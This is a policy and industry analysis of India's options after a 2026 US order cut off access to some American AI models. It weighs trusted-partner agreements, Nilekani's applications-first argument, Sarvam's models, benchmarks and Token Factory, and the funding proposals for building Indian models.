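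Abhay Karandikar, a member of the government think tank NITI Aayog, said the order "only reinforces that India will have to become self-reliant in technology development". He admitted to the news agency PTI that India was behind in AI infrastructure and hardware, but he thought it was catching up.

The government also asked NITI Aayog to find gaps in its AI strategy. Free Press Journal, citing the Economic Times, reported that the recommendations could lead to a larger IndiaAI Mission or a new programme. One idea was to build more data centres so that processing stays in India, but this alone would not prevent access from being cut off.

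Kapoor and Zutshi think a list of purchases and subsidies is not enough. They want an "AI continuity doctrine", a settled policy for keeping the country running as access to frontier models becomes more restricted. They also think India needs research institutions that can support many competing laboratories, "ten Sarvams" instead of one. Such institutions take decades to build, so the proposal does little for a hospital or bank that loses access to its model next year.

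### Proposals for trusted-partner status

A quicker remedy would be an agreement with Washington. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, told Gupta that India should not settle for access at US discretion. He wants the United States to treat India as it treats its allies, or at least to adopt a transparent framework for trusted partners that draws on Pax Silica. Jaspreet Bindra of the company AI&Beyond fears that case-by-case approval would turn access to AI into a bargaining chip. He proposes published tiers of eligibility, similar to US technology partnerships with its closest allies or with the Quad, its group with India, Japan and Australia.

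Published access tiers would help India only if it were placed in a high tier. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, sorted countries into tiers and would have left India outside the least restricted group, according to TechRepublic's *India’s Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits*. The Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule.

Friendly status alone also probably would not have helped in June. The order made no exception for allies. When Lutnick first relaxed it, he exempted particular organisations rather than countries, and all of those organisations were American, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out. An agreement would be worth more than Krishnan's assurance only if it bound the Commerce Department, for example through a standing licence exemption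 for Indian users or a minimum notice period. The United States would probably still insist on an exception for national security, its stated reason for the June order.

India might have to give something in return for trusted-partner status with the US. Indian companies are considering Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and Qwen as a fallback if the US cuts off access. Bindra warns that Washington may read widespread use of these models as a geopolitical signal, which could make it harder for India to win that status.

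### Is the danger exaggerated?

The interruptions were short, as people who favour partnership can point out. Nayara had its email back in about two days, and Fable 5 returned in under three weeks. But customers could not know this when the services stopped. A hospital that loses a model has to decide whether to wait or start moving to another one, and the money spent on moving is wasted if the first model soon returns. Gupta reports that companies that switch are unlikely to return soon, because they would have to repeat performance tests, retraining and regulatory certification. CERT-In's wait for Mythos also shows that access can remain limited long after an order ends.

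The June order named only two models, and Anthropic's other, older models stayed online, so most customers had something to fall back on. Last year's model is often adequate for ordinary office work. It is a weaker fallback in cybersecurity, where a defender with an old model may face an attacker with a new one.

The June events are also a poor test of how hard it is to replace a model, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and few Indian institutions could have come to depend on it. An order against a model that banks had used for a year would do far more damage, and the legal theory behind the June order would also cover older models.

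The most persuasive reply is that a cutoff would cause American AI companies to lose business. Industry estimates rank India as Anthropic's second-largest market by consumption, and OpenAI has even more users there. Both companies pressed the government to restore or widen access. US officials also want India in Pax Silica and have reason to keep it from turning to Chinese suppliers. A deliberate and lasting ban on India alone therefore seems unlikely while relations stay reasonably good.

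These interests did not prevent the June order, but they helped to shorten it, and they may have had more effect because Americans had lost Fable 5 too. If AI companies learn to verify nationality, a future order could shut out foreigners without affecting US customers. Washington would then face less pressure at home to lift it, and Indian users might wait longer.

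## Applications on foreign models or models built in India

Nandan Nilekani, the chairman of Infosys, has argued since 2024 that India should leave the largest models to others and become the "use-case capital" of AI, the country that leads in applying it at scale. The US order of June 2026 strengthened the case for Indian models, but he repeated his argument in New Delhi on 6 August, eight weeks later.

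### Nilekani's case for applications

Nilekani, the architect of India's digital identity system, Aadhaar, said at an event in Bengaluru in May 2024 that India was "not in the arms race to build the next LLM", according to Inc42's *India Needs To Prioritise Citizen-First AI Models, Says Nandan Nilekani*. A large language model (LLM) is a foundation model that works mainly with text. In October 2024 Nilekani proposed leaving such models to "the big boys in the (Silicon) Valley", as quoted in Infinity Compliance's *‘Let the big boys in the Valley do it’*.

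According to IANS's *India poised to lead next phase of AI revolution* (2026), he expects large models, chips and data centres to become commodities, with many suppliers selling much the same thing at a low price. The profits would then go to companies that build applications. He thinks India has a head start in applications because its digital identity and payment systems already reach most of the population, and a new service for farmers or patients can use both from launch. If he is right, an Indian rival to ChatGPT would cost billions and give the country something it could soon buy cheaply.

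Nilekani supports some model building. In August 2024 he recommended "much smaller, targeted, more secure, cost-effective AI models", according to The Hindu's *Frugal engineering can make AI cost-effective for India*. He was speaking at a product launch by Sarvam, which now warns against dependence on foreign AI. He also suggested using the big foreign models to write training examples for small Indian ones. This would need the big developers' consent, since OpenAI's terms have long barred customers from using its models' answers to develop competing models. A crop-advice model might not count as a competitor, but a general Hindi chatbot probably would.

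Infosys has a commercial interest in this argument. It builds and runs software for other companies, so it gains if the money in AI moves to applications, whoever makes the models.

### Support from Tata and OpenAI

Outlook Business reported after the US order in June that N. Chandrasekaran of Tata also thinks practical uses of AI could create more value than a race to build the largest models. His group has a commercial interest in foreign models too. TCS has a data centre contract with OpenAI, and on 11 June, the day before the order, it announced a partnership with Anthropic to train 50,000 employees on Anthropic's Claude models.

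OpenAI's advice to India has softened. In Delhi in June 2023, an investor asked Sam Altman whether a small Indian team with $10 million could build a substantial foundation model. Altman answered that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us" on training such models, and that Indians should try anyway. When he returned in February 2025, he said India should be among the leaders in AI, including in building models. OpenAI has since offered India free credits, teacher training and computing capacity, which help Indians use OpenAI's models but do little to help anyone train a competing one.

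### Can India rely on a commodity?

Nilekani seems right that many models are becoming interchangeable. The US delivery company DoorDash told a congressional inquiry that it used 25 families of Chinese models. It could replace most of them almost immediately, although replacing one built into a larger system might take up to six months (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*).

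But a low price does not guarantee supply. Oil is a commodity, yet importing countries still suffer when exporters impose an embargo. Most leading models come from the United States and China, so India has few alternatives if either country restricts access. "American AI models are bound to American geopolitics," the policy expert Prasanto Roy said in The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. France's Mistral offers a third source, but a bank that needs the best available model for cybersecurity may not find it there.

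The brokerage Bernstein disputes the idea that profits will move to applications. Its 2025 analysis, summarised by Outlook Business in *OpenAI, Google & Perplexity’s Entry Puts India’s Tech Sovereignty at Risk*, argued that applications are the part of the AI industry most likely to become a commodity. Bernstein cited experiments in which general models, given an industry's data and suitable prompts, rivalled specialist ones. A startup that sells a tool for summarising contracts can lose its business when ChatGPT gains the same function.

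This objection is strongest against applications that add little to the model they run on. JioHotstar's cricket assistant would be harder to displace, because the company also holds the right to stream the matches. Indian firms with exclusive data, regulatory licences or large sales networks can keep some of the profit even if they rent the model.

India's identity and payment systems may also help foreign companies as much as Indian ones. Bernstein noted that US companies already control the main search, messaging, social media and shopping services that Indians use. When India banned TikTok, no Indian app replaced it, and Instagram gained its audience. Public systems make it easier to launch a service, but India would need other measures, such as government purchasing rules, to favour Indian suppliers.

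### Do cheap foreign services crowd out Indian builders?

Bernstein also warned that cheap subscriptions would capture users before Indian builders had a product to offer them. It cited ChatGPT Go, free Gemini Pro for students, and a free year of the AI search service Perplexity for customers of the telecoms company Airtel. OpenAI later offered Go free for a year, which made it even harder for Indian builders to compete.

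ChatGPT is now much bigger in India than Sarvam. It had 330 million monthly users there by May 2026, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower cited in *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). Indians spent about ₹112.8 crore on ChatGPT between April and June, even though many had ChatGPT Go for free. Sarvam's revenue for the entire financial year to March was ₹45.1 crore, or two-fifths of that amount.

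These figures do not prove that OpenAI took Sarvam's customers. Sarvam sells largely to companies and public bodies, and its revenue was only ₹1.5 crore the year before. Its technology powers Aadhaar's voice services in ten languages, and SBI Life Insurance is introducing Sarvam's conversational software for 80 million customers. Cheap foreign subscriptions are a bigger obstacle for Indian companies that want to sell chatbots to the public.

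Bernstein's remedies include reserving critical AI contracts for Indian companies and requiring 51% Indian ownership of some AI operations. An ownership rule could cause trouble even for Sarvam, whose investors include the American firms Khosla Ventures, Lightspeed and Nvidia.

### Would India lose the skill to train models?

Engineers learn to train large models mainly by training them. If no Indian company trained them, India would have fewer people able to judge a foreign model or modify an open-weight one. Building small models, as Nilekani proposes, would preserve some of this skill but teach engineers little about running a training job across thousands of chips.

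Naveen Ashish and Jaijit Bhattacharya replied to Nilekani in *Why India Must Build Its Own Language Models*, published in Outlook Business. They deny that a useful model needs enormous computing power and think models trained on good data in Tamil, Marathi or Assamese can outperform larger foreign ones in those languages.

Several of their methods, however, need an existing large model. Fine-tuning adjusts a trained model, pruning removes parts of one, and distillation trains a small model to imitate a bigger one. Ashish and Bhattacharya therefore make a good case that India can adapt models cheaply, which Nilekani also believes. They offer less evidence that it can cheaply train a general-purpose model from scratch.

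### What Sarvam has built

Sarvam has taken on the harder task of building models in India. It trained its 30-billion and 105-billion-parameter models from scratch, on chips that the IndiaAI Mission subsidised, and released them with open weights. Both use a "mixture of experts" design, which makes them cheaper to run by activating only some of the parameters at each step. The larger model activates about 10 billion at a time.

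The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines results on reasoning, knowledge and practical tasks into a single score. In Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), published in April, the larger model came last among five open-weight models of about its size:

| Model | Country of developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | United States | 33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | France | 27 |
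| GLM-4.5-Air | China | 23 |
| INTELLECT-3 | United States | 22 |
| Sarvam 105B | India | 18 |

An Indian company could therefore download a stronger model from OpenAI for free and keep using it whatever the US government later ordered. Sarvam's model was especially weak at difficult programming tasks in a computer terminal, completing 1.5% of them, compared with 20.5% for GLM-4.5-Air. It also tended to guess when it lacked the information to answer. But it scored higher than GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 on some other tasks that require using tools over several steps.

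Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* reports better results for the company's models. The larger one narrowly beat OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B on a standard test of general knowledge, 90.6 to 90.0, and on a set of mathematics problems, 98.6 to 97.0. These two tests reveal little about how the models differ, since nearly all the models compared get most of the answers right. On a test of fixing real software faults, Sarvam's model scored 45.0 and OpenAI's scored 50.6.

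Sarvam's best claim to an advantage is in Indian languages. The company translated 110 English prompts into 22 Indian languages and had Google's Gemini 3 choose between its models' answers and those of competitors. The larger Sarvam model won about 90% of the comparisons. Because the prompts were translated from English, the test is a better measure of how well the model writes Indian languages than of how well it handles the questions Indians actually ask. Sarvam also used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to write the reference answers, so the evaluation depended on two American models.

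Sarvam's system also has a cost advantage. AI models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and developers usually pay by the token. Many models split words in Indian languages into more pieces than English words, so the same sentence costs more to process in an Indian language. Sarvam designed its system to use fewer tokens for Indian languages, with the largest savings in less common ones such as Odia, Santali and Manipuri.

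In November 2026 Sarvam released an upgraded version, Sarvam-105B-1711, at ₹25 per million tokens of output. Kanchwala reports in *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* that it performs about as well on the company's benchmarks as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models. It would be good enough for many customer service jobs, but it is not a frontier model.

### Sarvam's next model and Krutrim's retreat

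In July, Sarvam announced a model with more than a trillion parameters, which it plans to sell at a fifth of its global rivals' prices, according to Kanchwala's *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*. The company has raised about $349 million since 2023, including $75 million from Nvidia, and investors value it at $1.51 billion. It had about 2,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in August and hopes to reach 10,000.

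Nvidia is both an investor in Sarvam and its supplier. Sarvam says it developed every stage of its training in-house, while Nvidia says its engineers helped build the models. Both accounts can be true, but Sarvam will still need Nvidia's chips, and probably its help, for the next model.

Krutrim, a startup founded by Bhavish Aggarwal of the ride-hailing company Ola, has turned from foundation models to cloud and infrastructure services. It was previously developing a model for Indian languages based on one from Mistral and Nvidia, according to Nvidia's *India Enterprises Serve Over a Billion Local Language Speakers*. Krutrim reported revenue of ₹300 crore for the 2026 financial year, more than six times Sarvam's.

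Krutrim's change of direction supports Nilekani's view that model building is a hard way to make money. It is weaker evidence for his prediction about applications, because Krutrim moved into infrastructure, which he expects to become a commodity. Sarvam has also become more commercial. In November it appointed Sashikumar Sreedharan, a former head of Google Cloud in India, as president and chief business officer, according to Business Today's *Sarvam's next big bet* (2026).

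### How much would it cost to catch up?

After the June order, Mohandas Pai, a former chief financial officer of Infosys, called for a sovereign AI fund of ₹50,000 crore (about $5 billion) a year. He also wanted ₹2 lakh crore (about $21 billion) in credit guarantees for cloud infrastructure, hardware and semiconductors. Pai invests in Indian technology companies and could benefit from such spending.

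The IndiaAI Mission's ₹10,372 crore budget covers five years, averaging about ₹2,074 crore a year. Pai's fund would spend about 24 times as much each year, and in its first year would spend nearly five times the Mission's entire budget. The Next Web calculated that the fund would quadruple annual spending, but it treated the Mission's five-year budget as one year's.

India is far behind in private AI investment. Bernstein put the total from 2013 to 2024 at about $471 billion in the United States, $119 billion in China and $11 billion in India. Even Pai's fund would not close that gap soon. Hemant Mohapatra of Lightspeed, one of Sarvam's investors, thinks talent and access to computing power matter more than capital.

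Sixteen approvals for builders of foundation models account for about 83% of the Mission's committed computing subsidies, while researchers, students and fellows receive 0.8%. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan cite these figures from an analysis by ThePrint in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* and argue that subsidies for a few chosen companies cannot create an industry. They want wider access to computing and more room for companies to fail and try again. If Pai's fund followed the current pattern, it would mainly increase funding for a few builders.

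### Small models and foreign partners

Sridhar Vembu, founder of the business software company Zoho, wants Indian organisations to use smaller and open-weight models, including Chinese ones, as a cheaper way to avoid depending on American systems that Washington can switch off. "Globalization is dead and Bharat must find her own way ahead," he wrote after the June order, using a Hindi name for India. Zoho has an interest here too, because it trains models of various sizes for its own products.

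Vembu and Nilekani agree more than their language suggests. Both favour small models for specific jobs, but Vembu takes the risk of renting large models much more seriously.

Joshi (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, recommends "managed interdependence" in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*. Under this approach, a country builds what it can, spreads its remaining dependence among several partners and negotiates the terms. Wyckoff, Kyosovska and colleagues (2026) favour the same idea in *Is AI sovereignty possible?*, partly because they fear that sovereign AI programmes will waste public money and protect weak local firms.

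Joshi's main example is a supercomputer that G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates, agreed to establish in India with the US chip company Cerebras. Emirati money funds it, and Indian rules govern the data. But the most important outside control remains, because the chips are American and the US government could restrict their supply.

After the Biden administration restricted exports to the United Arab Emirates in 2023 over its ties with Chinese technology firms, the country reduced those ties and brought its security standards closer to Washington's. It gained more reliable access to American technology but became more dependent on the United States. India might get similar terms by bargaining, though giving up Chinese open-weight models would be harder once its companies had built on them.

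### Sarvam's Token Factory

Indian companies are already building on Chinese models, and Sarvam is helping them. Its Token Factory gives developers access to several models through one API, including Sarvam's own model and open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI.

The launch coincided with Raghavan's speech about digital colonialism and provoked an online backlash. Critics asked why a company that had received public support to build Indian AI was selling Chinese models, as reported in Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026). Sarvam's other co-founder, Pratyush Kumar, replied: "We haven't changed our motto." He said that building models takes a lot of capital and that selling access brings in revenue. Raghavan added that private investors had paid for all the chips behind the service.

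Sarvam says it handles more than 450 billion tokens a day on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Sarvam AI's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017* lists a price of ₹55 per million output tokens until the end of 2026, more than twice the price of Sarvam's own upgraded model. Customers who choose DeepSeek presumably want something that Sarvam's model cannot yet do. The revenue could help Sarvam close that gap, but it could also make reselling more attractive than research.

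Token Factory protects its users in two ways. Their data stays in India, as Raghavan stressed, because Sarvam runs the models itself. The Chinese and US governments also cannot remotely switch off a copy of a model that Sarvam already holds.

Hosting data locally does not ensure that it is safe. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan write that underground marketplaces now sell prompts and answers taken from companies that run AI models, for about $1,000 per terabyte. They say India has no mature security standard for such companies. An Indian bank that uses Token Factory must trust Sarvam's security, just as it would have to trust OpenAI's.

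Users of Chinese models also face American pressure. The US coding company Cursor built its main model by training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 further on code. In November, two committees of the House of Representatives disclosed that Cursor's developer planned to explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", but had made no decision. Indian software exporters may have to consider phasing them out too if their American customers object, even when the model runs entirely in India.

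Sarvam still needs imported chips to expand the service, and it relies on Chinese laboratories to keep publishing their models. If they stopped, Sarvam could further train the copies it already has, as Cursor did with Kimi, or replace them with its own trillion-parameter model, if that model succeeds.
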